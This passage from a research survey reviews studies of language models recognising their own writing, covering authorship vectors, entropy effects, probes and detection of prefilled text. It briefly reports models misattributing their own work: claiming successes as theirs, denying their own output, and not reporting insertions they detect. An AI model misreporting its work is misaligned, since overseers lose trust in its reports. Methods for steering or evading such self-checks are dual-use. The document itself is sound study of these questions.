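GPT and Claude models wrote 40% of the texts, but the models being tested named them in 94.0% of guesses for short texts and 97.7% for long ones. Telling the tested models in advance which ten models had written the texts barely changed the results.

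Judging by their written reasoning, one cause may be that the models often considered GPT, Claude and sometimes Gemini top-tier and attributed good writing to them. Some of their clues were also wrong. GPT-5 attributed one text to Claude because of the phrase "not merely X but Y", but Gemini had written it and used "not merely" more than any other model in the experiment.

Models may also lack information about their own names. Developers usually finish collecting a model's training data before its name appears on the web, and GPT-5 once rejected "gpt-5" as an answer on the grounds that no such model had been released. This can't explain everything, because nine of the ten models always named the right family when asked who they were. The tenth, GLM, did so only half the time and otherwise said it was Claude.

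The best models that Desai and colleagues tested in 2026 are much better at the related task of naming the company whose model wrote a text, so these failures don't show a limit on what language models can do. But even those models sometimes seemed to name Claude because they didn't recognise the real author.

### Single texts and human alternatives

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Surgery*, investigate why models that do well at recognising their own writing in pairs of texts fail with single texts. They rely on earlier studies for the result with pairs, and test three small models on single texts using the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The table shows accuracy for each alternative author; guessing would score 50%.

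| Model | People | ChatGPT | Qwen | Llama | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 46.2% | 32.9% | – | 31.9% | 46.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0% | 50.0% | 49.7% | – | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B | 63.6% | 38.2% | 45.4% | 48.0% | – |

Only one score is above 50%, but scores far below 50% also show that a model responds differently to its own texts and another model's. Qwen's accuracy was 32.9%. If half the texts in the comparison were its own, it identified ChatGPT's texts as its own about 34 percentage points more often than the texts it had actually written. Zhou and colleagues argue that a model's activations can separate its own text from others' even when its answers do not.

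Some tests compare a model's own writing only with text written by people. Laine and colleagues included two such tests in the Situational Awareness Dataset (2024), which tests what models know about themselves and their circumstances. Li, Xu and colleagues adapted both for newer models in *AwarenessBench* (2026).

In these tests, a model continues the opening of a text, and the researchers pair its continuation with the original human one. They label the two authors Entity 1 and Entity 2. In one task, the model has to say which entity it is. In the other, it sees a second pair of texts and has to match each text to one of the entities.

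A model can pass both tasks without recognising its own writing in particular. For the first, it only needs to know that it is an AI and notice which continuation looks machine-written. The second requires even less, because a model could notice that Entity 1 uses long sentences and look for long sentences in the new pair.

Zhou and colleagues cite Laine and colleagues' original experiments as evidence of self-recognition in larger models. Li and colleagues tested 18 models, the newest from August 2025. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above 50 out of 100 on every ability in the benchmark, so it did better at self-recognition than it would have by guessing. Other models may have done so too, but the benchmark's overall self-awareness score doesn't show whether they did, because it averages self-recognition with three other abilities, such as judging whether one can answer a question.

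### Why the results differ

The table brings the main results together. A dash means that there is no comparable figure for length.

| Study | Models | Other authors | Presentation | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panickssery and colleagues | GPT-4 | People and two models | Pair | One sentence or 3–4 lines | 73.5% correct |
| Panickssery and colleagues | GPT-4 | People and two models | Single | One sentence or 3–4 lines | Better than guessing, but rarely claims a text |
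| Davidson and colleagues | Ten models | Nine models | Two, three or five answers | Up to 100 words | 37–67% correct without introductions or refusals |
| Bai and colleagues | Ten models | Nine models | Single, yes or no | About 100 or 500 words | 82.1% or 72.3% correct; always "no" scores 90% |
| Bai and colleagues | Ten models | Nine models | Single, list of ten names | About 100 or 500 words | 10.3–10.9% correct; guessing scores 10% |
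| Zhou and colleagues | Three small models | People | Single | – | 45–64% correct |
| Zhou and colleagues | Three small models | Other models | Single | – | 32–50% correct |
| Li and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People | Pair | – | More than 50% correct |

Models sometimes fail to recognise a single text as their own because they are reluctant to claim authorship. In one case, GPT-5 wrote that "claiming authorship without certainty isn't a good idea" and leaned towards "no". Bai and colleagues say developers may have deliberately trained commercial models this way to keep them from appearing self-conscious. A paired test avoids this problem because the model has to choose one of the texts.

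But reluctance to answer "yes" can't fully explain why models do worse on single texts than on pairs. Panickssery and colleagues scored single texts by comparing two probabilities, which largely cancels out a general reluctance, and their models still did worse. Pairs probably help because the model can compare the two texts directly. Reluctance also can't explain the results of Davidson and colleagues, whose models always had to choose an answer.

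Choosing by quality explains more of the results. It fits the shared ranking in the security questions and the concentration of guesses on GPT and Claude. It could also explain why Llama 2 failed to pick out its own summaries when the alternative was by a stronger model, and why Qwen identified ChatGPT's texts as its own. It fits less well with the finding that GPT-4 was no better at distinguishing its own summaries from Llama 2's than from GPT-3.5's. A model that chose by quality should find the weakest writer's summaries easiest to reject.

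The remaining explanation is that models are better at distinguishing their own writing from human writing than from other models' writing. Panickssery and colleagues saw this in all three models they tested. Zhou and colleagues got mixed results. DeepSeek did much better when the other text was written by a person than when it was written by another model, but Llama did slightly worse.

This difference could inflate GPT-4's 73.5%, but it can't fully explain it. Even if GPT-4 had always picked its own summary over a human one, it would still have needed to average about 60% against the two other models, assuming that the three alternatives count equally. Telling AI text from human text would not be enough to reach that 60%, since both summaries in those comparisons were written by AI. The 60% may still not reflect self-recognition, because GPT-4 was the strongest of the three models and could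 have reached it by choosing the better summary.

A convincing test of self-recognition would therefore need to compare a model's own text with equally good text by other models. The proposal to ask a predictor only for human writing can fail even if the predictor doesn't recognise its own text, because recognising that an AI wrote its context is enough. These studies also tested only chatbots, and base models may behave differently, as Ackerman and Panickssery found with the base and chat versions of one Llama model.

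## How Llama models recognise their own text

Researchers can read and alter the activations of Llama models to study how a model recognises its own writing. Meta has released both base and assistant-tuned versions, so researchers can also compare the two to study whether post-training gives a model that ability. Most of the detailed evidence comes from Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-70B.

### Llama-3-8B and its base version

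Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8B-Instruct*, tested whether the chat and base versions of Llama3-8B could tell their own text from text by people. They used four collections: news summaries from CNN and the Daily Mail, one-sentence BBC summaries, answers about Wikipedia articles, and continuations of texts such as Reddit posts. The model was also given the source text and the writer's instructions.

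When the chat model had to choose between two texts, it could tell its own from a human's in all four collections, and from other models' in three. Some of this success came from length, because the chat model usually wrote more than people did and tended to pick the longer text. After the researchers trimmed all the texts to the same length, it could still tell its own text from a human's, though mostly less often. It did much worse or failed completely when the other text came from another chat model.

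The base model also used length but wrongly picked the shorter text as its own. Ackerman and Panickssery suggest that the chat model had learned in post-training that its answers run long. If so, using length is a crude form of self-knowledge, although it doesn't help the model distinguish its text from that of another model that also writes long answers.

In a harder test, each model was shown one text at a time and asked whether it had written that text. The table shows how often the model gave "yes" a higher probability for its own text than for the human-written one. Random guessing would score 50%.

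| Collection | Chat model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail summaries | 57.2% | 50.0% |
| BBC summaries | 61.0% | 50.3% |
| Wikipedia answers | 52.3% | 49.5% |
| Continuations | 65.8% | 48.5% |

The chat model's advantage is small, but it is statistically significant in every collection except the Wikipedia answers. It also depends on context when the text is short. Without the article and instructions, the score on BBC summaries fell to 40.6%, significantly worse than guessing, while the score on continuations of about 400 tokens stayed at 65.6%.

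The chat model made little use of perplexity. Its own text had a lower perplexity than the human text in 99% of the pairs of continuations, so always picking the less surprising text would have been right 99% of the time. But the correlation between relative perplexity and the model's choices was −0.04 on those pairs, and it did not exceed 0.16 in any comparison.

Ackerman and Panickssery conclude that the chat model most likely learned its own style from exposure to its outputs during post-training. The base model's failure is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because nobody trained the base model to answer questions about itself, and it may not connect the word "you" with anything in particular. Its scores near 50% show that its answers did not depend on who wrote the text, but it may still have had information about the author.

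### The authorship vector

To find out how the chat model represents authorship, Ackerman and Panickssery collected 734 pairs of texts that the model had judged confidently and correctly. Each pair had one text by the model and one by a person. They asked the model about these texts again with two options, such as "Me" and "Someone else", and varied which option was A and which was B. They kept the 290 pairs where the model was right about both texts.

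At each layer, they subtracted the average activations for human texts from the average for the model's own texts. The difference is a direction in the space of activations, which can be called the authorship vector. To keep it from simply encoding the answer's wording, they built a second vector from prompts that asked for outputs such as "A" or "B", "Yes" or "No", and "I" or "He". If $n$ is this second vector, scaled to length 1, the corrected authorship vector is

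$$v'=v-(v\cdot n)\,n,\qquad\text{where } v=\bar h_{\text{own}}-\bar h_{\text{human}}.$$

Adding the vector to the activations at layers 14 to 16, near the middle of the network, could make the model claim to have written essentially every text, and subtracting it could make the model deny writing any. When asked who wrote a news report about election lawsuits, the unaltered model suggested a journalist, while the altered one answered "I think that I wrote this!" The altered model also claimed to be Optimus Prime, the Tesla robot, so the vector represents a broader idea of self than just authorship. Adding it did not make the model agree more often in an unrelated test about people's names.

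The researchers also added the vector only to the text being judged, without adding it to the activations that produce the answer. This still changed the verdict, even when the model had to choose between two texts by answering "1" or "2". Neither number means "me", so a general push towards saying "me" can't explain the result.

These experiments show that the vector can change the model's answer, but the model may not normally rely on it. Removing the vector is a better test of whether it does. When the researchers removed it just before the model answered, the rate at which the model claimed authorship fell from about 50% to under 30%, whoever had written the text. The model therefore seems to use the vector when it claims a text as its own. This does not show that removing the vector made the model worse at telling authors apart, because the rate would also fall if the model had only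 become more reluctant to say "me".

Removing the vector from the texts themselves had much less effect. It lowered the probability of the correct answer in 53% to 58% of trials, compared with the roughly 50% expected from an irrelevant change. Most of the information about the author must therefore reach the verdict in some other way.

The vector may mainly reflect the Assistant's style. The texts that activated it most were cheerful and encouraging, while those that activated it least included rude forum comments and technical prose. In the base model, Llama's text also activated the vector more than human text did, but the activation was unrelated to that model's answers. Post-training may therefore teach the model to base claims of authorship on information it already had.

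### Lower entropy after the model's own words

Asvin G. and Lindsey measured lower entropy when Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct read its own answers, but this might only mean that those answers are easy for any model to predict.

Five assistant-tuned models (Llama, Qwen-2.5-72B, Gemma-2-27B, DeepSeek-67B and Yi-1.5-34B) read their own and one another's answers to the same 20 questions. Each model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. If Llama's answers were simply the easiest, the other four models would have had their lowest entropy on those too.

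The paper's headline claim is that entropy is three to four times lower on a model's own text, but the difference was much smaller in the comparison between models. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat answers and 1.74 nats on ordinary web pages, but web pages differ from chat answers in format and subject as well as author. The comparison between models used answers to the same questions in the same format, and models of about 70 billion parameters had an entropy advantage of 0.1 to 0.4 nats on their own text. This is equivalent to having 10% to 33% fewer equally likely next tokens to choose from.

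Models of about 2 billion parameters showed essentially no advantage, and some had slightly higher entropy on their own text. The advantage grew steadily through models of about 8, 30 and 70 billion parameters. Each size group contained only two or three models, and the models also differed in their training.

OLMo-3 32B allows a cleaner comparison because its developers released a version of the model after each stage of post-training. The stages were supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers, preference training by direct preference optimisation (DPO), and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that a program can check. The table compares OLMo's entropy on its own text with its average entropy on text from the five other models.

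| Stage | In the Assistant's turn | In the user's turn | Without chat formatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| After SFT | Lower on its own text | Higher on its own text | Higher on its own text |
| After DPO | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| After RLVR | Lower, with a wider gap | Lower, with a wider gap | Lower, with a wider gap |

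SFT and DPO can train a model entirely on text it did not write, and Asvin G. and Lindsey count both as off-policy methods. Their result makes it less likely that a model must train on its own output to react to it, a requirement that Ackerman and Panickssery's explanation would suggest. However, the two studies measure different abilities, since the OLMo models never had to identify a text as their own.

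One weakness of the sequence is that each version of OLMo read its own answers, so the text and the reader both changed from stage to stage. RLVR might have made OLMo's answers more predictable for every model. Having the other five models read each version's answers would have tested this, as it did in the comparison between models.

### Surprise as a cause of lower entropy

Asvin G. and Lindsey think that the model partly reacts to how surprising the text is. To test this, they took a fixed context, added one next token at a time, and measured how the model's entropy changed. If $H$ is the entropy before the token, $S$ the token's surprise and $H'$ the entropy after it, the results roughly fit

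$$\frac{H'-H}{H}\approx a\,\frac{S-H}{H}+\beta.$$

Here $S-H$ is how much more surprising the token was than expected. As an invented example, suppose $a$ is 0.3, $\beta$ is 0 and the entropy is 1 nat. A token with a surprise of 2 nats then raises the entropy to 1.3 nats, and one with a surprise of 0.2 nats lowers it to 0.76 nats.

The value of $a$ was similar in the base and chat models, but $\beta$ was strongly negative when the model began the Assistant's answer in a chat. If $\beta$ were −0.4 in the invented example, even a token exactly as surprising as expected would lower the entropy from 1 nat to 0.6. Post-training therefore seems to add a general tendency to become more certain when answering as the Assistant.

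The researchers then altered the model's internal representation of surprise. They grouped activations by how surprising the latest token was, averaged each group, and pushed the model's activations towards one of these averages. Pushing towards the low-surprise averages lowered the entropy of the next prediction, and pushing towards the high-surprise ones raised it. Doing the same with the model's representation of its own entropy had almost no effect. The target entropies spanned 0.93 nats, but the actual entropy changed by only 0.04 nats in chats and 0.06 nats on web text.

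Another model's answer contains more words that Llama would not have chosen, which raises Llama's surprise and makes it less certain about the next word. This explains at least part of how Llama recognises its own text without requiring it to know who wrote it. Asvin G. and Lindsey leave open whether the model also recognises its own style or character.

### Detecting inserted words

Developers and users can often prefill a chatbot's answer, which means inserting words at the start for the model to continue from. To detect this, the model must distinguish the inserted words from what it would have written in that conversation. This differs from recognising an essay it wrote earlier, because the model still has the activations from before the answer began.

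Asvin G. and Lindsey first tested whether Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct commits to a subject before it writes. They asked it 50 times each to think of a food, a sport and items from six other categories, and its choices varied much less than the base model's. When they inserted an opening about a different subject, such as haggis, its entropy over the rest of the answer rose. (One sentence in the paper has this reversed, but the figure and the discussion both indicate a rise.) In the base model, such an opening lowered entropy, presumably by settling what the answer was about.

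The researchers then told the chat model that its opening might have been inserted and asked whether it was. To find out what the model relied on, they altered its stored activations for the user's question, which it uses as it writes. For example, they replaced the activations for "Think of a food" with those for a request to describe haggis. A model that had freely written about pizza could then wrongly report that someone had inserted the opening. The change had this effect in all eight subjects at some point in the answer.

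The reverse change made the model miss real insertions. In the five subjects where it reliably detected short inserted openings, the model had put the probability of an insertion at 0.56 to 0.99. After the swap, that probability fell below 0.01 in four subjects and to 0.16 in the fifth. The swap worked even when the researchers made it after the model had finished its answer, just before it judged the text. The model therefore seems to compare the opening with its original plan only when it has to give a verdict.

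The researchers separated the part of the swap that lay along the representations of surprise and entropy from the rest. That part did not change the verdict, while the rest had the full effect. They take this as evidence that explicit reports use a different mechanism from the one behind the changes in entropy.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) found a similar dependence on earlier activations in Anthropic's Claude models. He showed a model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and replaced its answer with a random word, such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say the random word, the model usually called it an accident.

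Lindsey then repeated the test but added a representation of "bread" to the activations for the original sentence. Claude Opus 4.1 often accepted the word as intended and gave a made-up reason for it. Adding the representation of an unrelated word did not have this effect, and neither did adding "bread" only after the answer. The model was therefore partly checking what it had represented before the answer. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the effect most strongly, but Lindsey stresses that such abilities are still highly unreliable.

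This effect peaked slightly more than halfway through Opus 4.1's layers. In a related test, the same model had to report whether a researcher had added a concept to its activations. That ability peaked about two-thirds of the way through, so even two kinds of self-report can use different mechanisms. None of the base models Lindsey tested could do this second task. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) also finds no circuit for detecting added concepts in a base model, and identifies preference training such as DPO as the critical stage. OLMo's reaction to its own text also spread beyond the Assistant's turn at that stage.

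Newer models can also detect inserted text, but not consistently. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Wang, Mahajan and colleagues used harmless questions, such as whether a model prefers indie or blockbuster games. They kept only questions that the model answered the same way across seven rewordings, and inserted text that argued for the opposite choice. Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of these insertions, depending on the method, and never flagged its own unaltered text. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on inserted and unaltered text, was 55% to 68%.

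These rates are low partly because models tend not to report insertions they can detect. With the most effective prompt that Wang and colleagues tried, Opus 4.5 detected 95% of the insertions into its reasoning.

Models also used clues that had nothing to do with writing style. In one set of transcripts, the testing software had left hidden formatting tags in GPT-5.2's messages. Opus 4.5 cited the tags as a sign of another author, and removing them substantially changed its judgments. In a coding test, Gemini and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim work as their own if it had succeeded than if it had failed, while Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing almost everything, including most of its own successful work.

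### Which persona claims which text

In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, Asvin G. showed Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct finished one-sentence summaries, about 30 for each type of author, and recorded the probability that it answered "Me". The average was about 0.85 to 0.88 for the model's own summaries. For human summaries, it was near zero in the main results but 0.16 in a separate set of 20 in the appendix.

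The model was about as likely to attribute its base version's summaries to itself as it was its own. The paper also says that Llama can tell its text from that of other language models, but gives no figures for any specific model. These results therefore show that Llama can recognise that human summaries are not its own, but not that it can identify exactly which model wrote a summary.

The samples are small. If the model had answered yes or no to 30 independent summaries, a rate of 0.85 would have a margin of error of about 0.13. Averages of probabilities can be more precise, but small differences between authors could still be due to chance.

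Asvin G. studied the role of the Assistant by having the same model summarise 30 news articles as each of 22 personas, including a librarian, a pirate and a dragon. The model then judged all the summaries as each persona and as the ordinary Assistant. The table shows a few of the average probabilities of "Me".

| Persona judging | Persona that wrote the summary | Probability of "Me" |
|---|---|---|
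| Assistant | Librarian | 0.89 |
| Assistant | Pirate | 0.05 |
| Pirate | Dragon | 0.97 |
| Dragon | Pirate | 0.30 |
| Dragon | Poet | 0.96 |
| Poet | Dragon | 0.18 |

Personas averaged 0.78 when judging their own summaries. Personas that write much like the Assistant, such as the librarian and the professor, often claimed each other's work, and so did the more theatrical ones. But the table shows that in some pairs, one persona claimed the other's work much more often than the reverse.

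For each persona's summaries, Asvin G. subtracted the persona's own entropy from the Assistant's. The larger this gap was, the less likely the Assistant was to claim the summaries as its own when judging them, with a correlation of −0.81 across the 22 personas. The Assistant also claimed fewer summaries from personas whose activations were further from its own, with a correlation of −0.88.

### A likelihood ratio with the Assistant as the alternative

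The same calculation failed for the more theatrical judges. What predicted their answers better was how much lower the judge's entropy on a summary was than the Assistant's, whoever had actually written it. Asvin G. suggests that the model compares two explanations for a text, the current persona or the Assistant. If $q_e(x)$ is the probability that persona $e$ would write text $x$, and $q_{\text{Asst}}(x)$ the probability that the Assistant would, the evidence in favor of "Me" is

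$$\log q_e(x)-\log q_{\text{Asst}}(x).$$

Suppose a summary written by the dragon persona has a log-probability of −28 under the dragon, −35 under the pirate and −50 under the Assistant (these numbers are invented). If the model is playing the pirate and compares the pirate with the Assistant, the difference is +15, which looks like strong evidence that the pirate wrote the summary. If it compared the pirate with the dragon, the difference would be −7, and it would correctly reject the text as its own. But it might not make that comparison, because its prompt doesn't mention a dragon, whereas post-training has made the Assistant always available.

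Asvin G. also tried each of the other personas as the point of comparison. The Assistant ranked among the best three of 23 options for seven of the eight most theatrical judges, but between 15th and 22nd for judges that resembled it. The comparison with the Assistant therefore explains only some of the judgments.

The likelihood ratio also can't explain why the Assistant claims its own summaries and rejects human ones. When the Assistant is the judge, the formula subtracts a number from itself and always gives zero. Asvin G. tested the base model as an alternative for judges that resemble the Assistant, but its results were middling at best.

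The evidence for this interpretation is correlational and mostly based on entropy rather than the probability of the words in the summary. The two can differ greatly when the model is confident about the next word but the text contains a different one. A rule that chose between two entropy measures predicted the answers of judges not used to fit it with a correlation of 0.47, which is better than chance but leaves most of the variation unexplained. Nobody has found a circuit in the model that computes the ratio.

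In one experiment, pushing the model's activations along a direction related to entropy, throughout the prompt, raised the probability of "Me" to about 0.99 for both human summaries and the model's own. Pushing the other way lowered it to about 0.05 for both. This shows that the direction affects how likely the model is to claim a text, but it doesn't show that the model uses the direction to tell authors apart. When Asvin G. changed only the activations on the summary, a strong push either way made the model reject its own summaries, and none of the pushes made it claim the human ones.

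### Which "self" the model recognises

The Assistant almost never claims the pirate's summaries as its own, even though the same network wrote them, so "self" does not mean the network. It also rejects its own summaries when the sampling temperature is high enough to make the word choice erratic. The model's explicit claims therefore don't reliably match where a text came from.

The Assistant is a better candidate. The model attributes the librarian's summaries to itself as often as its own, and the authorship vector responds to cheerful, helpful prose. However, the chat model also attributes the base model's summaries to itself, even though the base model has no default Assistant character. Asvin G. suggests that the chat model recognises these summaries as something it could have written.

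Llama does not identify text as its own merely because the text is familiar or easy to predict. It classifies passages such as the Declaration of Independence as not its own, even though it has memorised them and predicts them with very low entropy. But these passages have famous authors, and Llama may classify them this way because it associates them with particular people. Equally predictable text by an unknown author would be a better test.

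The explicit claims about authorship fit best with a judgment about whether the current character could plausibly have written the text. Changes in entropy depend more on which model wrote it. When Asvin G. and Lindsey told all five models to write and read as pirates, each model still had its lowest entropy on its own pirate text. Llama's entropy was lower when the same persona wrote and read a text, and lowest when that persona was the default Assistant.

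"Self" can also mean whatever appears in the Assistant's turn of a conversation. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 25 open chat models identical texts labelled as coming from the Assistant, the user or the system, which supplies a developer's instructions, and asked the models who had written each one. Who had really written the text did not affect their answers.

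Seven models recognised the Assistant's message as their own. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, answered "you" with a probability of 0.77 for that message and at most 0.07 for the others. In 13 models, including those seven, internal activations clearly differed between the Assistant's message and the others. In every one of the seven that the researchers edited, replacing a small part of those activations with values from the user's version almost eliminated the model's claim to have written the message.

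A model may recognise a label rather than its own writing, and sometimes a formatting detail is enough. Qwen's chat format puts an empty reasoning section before the Assistant's earlier messages. When Li and colleagues left it out, the probability that Qwen answered "you" without reasoning fell from 0.79 to 0.10. Pasting text into the Assistant's turn may therefore produce a different verdict from pasting the same text into a question.

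### What the base-model results cover

The base models' failures do not show a general inability to detect AI text. In Ackerman and Panickssery's study, the base version of Llama-3-8B failed to say whether it or a human had written a text. In Asvin G. and Lindsey's study, the base models' entropy was no lower on text by their own model family than on text by other models. All of that text was AI-written, so this comparison does not show how base models react to human writing.

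A model's activations can also contain information about who wrote a text that doesn't appear in its output. In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) trained a simple classifier on Llama-3.1-8B's activations, and it separated the model's summaries from human ones with an AUROC of about 0.99. Perplexity computed without the prompt separated them no better than guessing. A base model that can't say "I wrote this" may still have activations that distinguish AI text from human text, and may use them to predict what comes next.

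## What a model's internal activations show that its answers do not

When a model is wrong about who wrote a passage, it may lack the information, or it may have it but fail to use it in its answer. Probes of the model's activations help distinguish these two explanations, in base models as well as chatbots.

### How to train a probe

The researcher records a model's activations for labelled texts at one layer, often at the last token, because the activations there can depend on all the earlier tokens. In Llama-3-8B this gives 4,096 numbers per text. Logistic regression then finds the weights that best predict the labels. These weights, scaled to length 1, define a direction $v$ in the space of activations. A new text with activations $h$ gets the score $h\cdot v$. If each text had only two activations and $v$ were (0.6, 0.8), a text with activations of 2 and 1 would score 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 ×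 1 = 2.0.

A logistic regression probe with thousands of weights can perfectly fit even random labels on a few hundred texts, so only its results on new texts count. As with any trained detector, researchers should match each human text with AI versions on the same subject, and they can cut all the texts to the same length. They should also keep all versions of a text together in either the training data or the test data. They can then shuffle the labels and train the probe again. If it still succeeds on new texts, something is wrong with the experiment.

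Even when a probe passes these checks, the model may not use the information the probe finds. Activations contain a lot of information about a text's vocabulary, punctuation and subject because it helps the model predict the next word. The probe learns from the researcher's labels how to combine these clues to classify the text as AI-written or human-written, but the model itself may never combine them that way.

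### Probes on new domains, languages and generators

Quaremba and colleagues compressed the 4,096 numbers in each layer of Llama-3-8B to 100, trained a probe on each layer, and averaged the probes' scores. They used four benchmarks, each divided into four subsets, with 1,500 training texts and 500 test texts per subset. The table shows the range of AUROC, first when the training and test texts came from the same subset, then when they came from different subsets of the same benchmark. The last column gives results for RoBERTa, the small language model behind several older detectors, after full fine-tuning on the same texts.

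| Difference between subsets | Probes, same subset | Probes, new subset | RoBERTa, new subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain (arXiv, Reddit, Yelp, news) | 1.00 | 0.94–0.99 | 0.78–0.91 |
| Language (English, German, Russian, Chinese) | 0.92–0.96 | 0.87–0.93 | 0.64–0.85 |
| Generator (Cohere, GPT-4, Llama, Mistral) | 0.97–0.99 | 0.93–0.99 | 0.91–0.97 |
| Wikipedia writing task | 0.90–0.98 | 0.81–0.95 | 0.74–0.85 |

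The probes did worst on new tasks when the AI had only extended a human paragraph or changed its style. The comparison with RoBERTa somewhat favors the probes, because full fine-tuning usually benefits from far more than 1,500 texts.

Each of these tests also changes mainly one thing at a time. For example, the subset for each domain contains text from several generators, so a probe trained on Reddit text and tested on arXiv text may encounter only generators it was trained on. Training a probe on one benchmark and testing it on another would have been a harder test.

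Some of the probes' success may come from quirks of the datasets. On arXiv texts cut to their first 25 characters, about four words, a probe trained on equally short texts had an AUROC of 0.85. The probe may have relied on how texts in that collection tend to begin, since four words generally reveal little about an author.

To find out why the probes transferred so well, Quaremba and colleagues compared the directions from the 16 subsets at layer 16. The directions were very similar within a benchmark and moderately similar between benchmarks. The researchers conclude that the probes recover a shared direction for "machineness", but say they have not established a universal one.

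They also found that the activations for machine text vary along fewer dimensions than those for human text, which they suggest is a plausible reason why a simple linear probe can separate the two. For the probe to work, the average activations must also differ, because no flat boundary could separate a narrow cloud of points from a wider one surrounding it.

The researchers tested how closely the probes' scores follow the amount of AI editing, using human texts that an AI had polished, from barely at all to heavily. They measured how much each text differed from the original by the characters changed, the words no longer shared and the similarity in meaning. They report that all three measures correlated strongly with the averaged probe scores, but only moderately with the scores of a single probe trained on all the layers at once.

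This doesn't require the model to represent a degree of machine authorship, since a simple count of words such as "underscore" would also rise with the amount of editing.

### German texts and a measure of sensitivity

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared what probes can read from a model's activations with what the model answers. The experiments used three collections of German texts:

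- **Chat messages.** Psychology students wrote short messages that nobody had published. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 wrote others on the same topics, with instructions to sound like someone in a private group chat. Laubrock cut every message to 25 words, which left 61 human and 239 AI messages.
- **Newspaper segments.** These were 38 human and 65 AI passages based on 14 local newspaper articles that were apparently never available online. GPT-5.4 wrote the AI versions from the same facts.
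- **Textbook summaries.** For 119 chapters, the collection pairs the textbook's own summary with one by ChatGPT 5.3.

A human original and all the AI texts based on it formed one group, and no group supplied both training and test texts.

Laubrock tested six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions. Laubrock asked each model whether a human or an AI had written the text, and measured how much more probable the answer "AI" was than "human" in the model's output. Laubrock averaged the scores over both orders of the two options in the question to remove any effect of order.

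Sensitivity, written $d'$, measures how well these scores separate the two kinds of text. If the scores of AI and human texts form two equally wide bell curves, $d'$ is the distance between their centres in standard deviations. Laubrock calculates it from the AUROC:

$$d'=\sqrt{2}\;\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC}),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share of the standard bell curve back into a position on it. A $d'$ of 0 is guessing, 1 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.76, and 2 to 0.92. Reluctance to answer "AI" lowers all the scores alike, so it leaves $d'$ unchanged. A negative $d'$ means that human texts tended to look more machine-written to the model than AI texts did.

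### What the probes found and what the models answered

Probes two thirds of the way through the network had a median $d'$ of 1.35 on the chats, 2.66 on the newspaper segments and 3.70 on the textbook summaries. These correspond to AUROCs of about 0.83, about 0.97 and more than 0.99. With shuffled labels, performance fell to chance.

But the information was also available without the models' internal processing. A classifier that used only word frequencies reached a $d'$ of 1.73 on the chats, better than the typical probe, and an AUROC of at least 0.99 on the other two collections. Another probe used only the average of the numbers that the network looks up for each token before any processing. Its $d'$ on the chats was 1.48. The activations deep in the network may therefore contain little about authorship beyond what the choice of words reveals.

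The models' own answers were far worse. The table gives $d'$ for each base model and then for its post-trained version, both asked the question in the same words.

| Model | Chats | Newspaper | Textbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.21 → −0.72 | 0.48 → −0.34 | 0.01 → −0.49 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.36 → −0.81 | −0.02 → 0.07 | 1.64 → 0.68 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.68 → −0.80 | −0.36 → −1.01 | 0.55 → −0.02 |
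| OLMo 2 7B | −0.07 → 0.28 | −0.14 → −0.45 | −0.12 → −0.44 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.23 → −0.70 | 0.07 → −0.07 | 0.43 → −0.04 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | −0.05 → −0.05 | 0.60 → 0.04 | 0.01 → 0.39 |

Post-training lowered sensitivity in 14 of the 18 comparisons, and by 0.34 on average over the six models (95% interval 0.11 to 0.56). The individual comparisons are much less reliable than the average, and only 8 of the 18 showed a fall under all three versions of the prompt that Laubrock tried. The models' chosen words also gave very little information, because in 23 of the 36 conditions behind the table the model chose the same answer for more than 95% of the texts.

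Larger models also did poorly on the chats. In a pilot study, four commercial models correctly labeled at most 16% of the AI messages. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the two that had written the messages, identified at most 7% and 14% of their own. Yet Opus's stated confidence separated human from AI messages with an AUROC between 0.69 and 0.90, depending on the prompt, which suggests that much of its failure came from a high threshold for answering "AI".

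In the chats, most of the smaller post-trained models instead treated long words, nouns, adjectives and hard-to-read sentences as signs of AI. But the AI messages in this collection used more verbs and adverbs, and the students used more long words. Laubrock suggests that the models had an outdated stereotype of AI prose as formal and elaborate. Sixteen labelled examples in the prompt often improved the answers, but the post-trained models still did worse than their base versions.

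### Where post-training changed the judgment

The fall in sensitivity could mean that post-training damaged the model's information about the text, or that it changed how the model uses that information to answer. To separate these explanations, Laubrock ran the same prompt through the base and fine-tuned versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, then copied activations from one version into the other.

Halfway through the network, copying the activations for the question and the answer cue after the text between the base and post-trained versions of a model carried over essentially the whole difference between them, while copying those for the text changed almost nothing. In the lower layers of Apertus, however, the text's activations also carried part of the difference. Probes trained on the text's activations in a base model worked on the post-trained version with little loss, and vice versa. Post-training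 therefore seems to have changed mainly how the model uses the text to answer the question. This evidence covers only two models, whose judgments were close to guessing to begin with.

The same gap between activations and answers appeared for statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes on the Apertus base model separated every true statement from its false counterpart, but the model's answers had a $d'$ of −0.88. After supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, its answers also separated them perfectly. In the fine-tuning data for OLMo 2 and Apertus, Laubrock found thousands of requests to judge whether a statement was true, but none to judge whether an AI had written a text.

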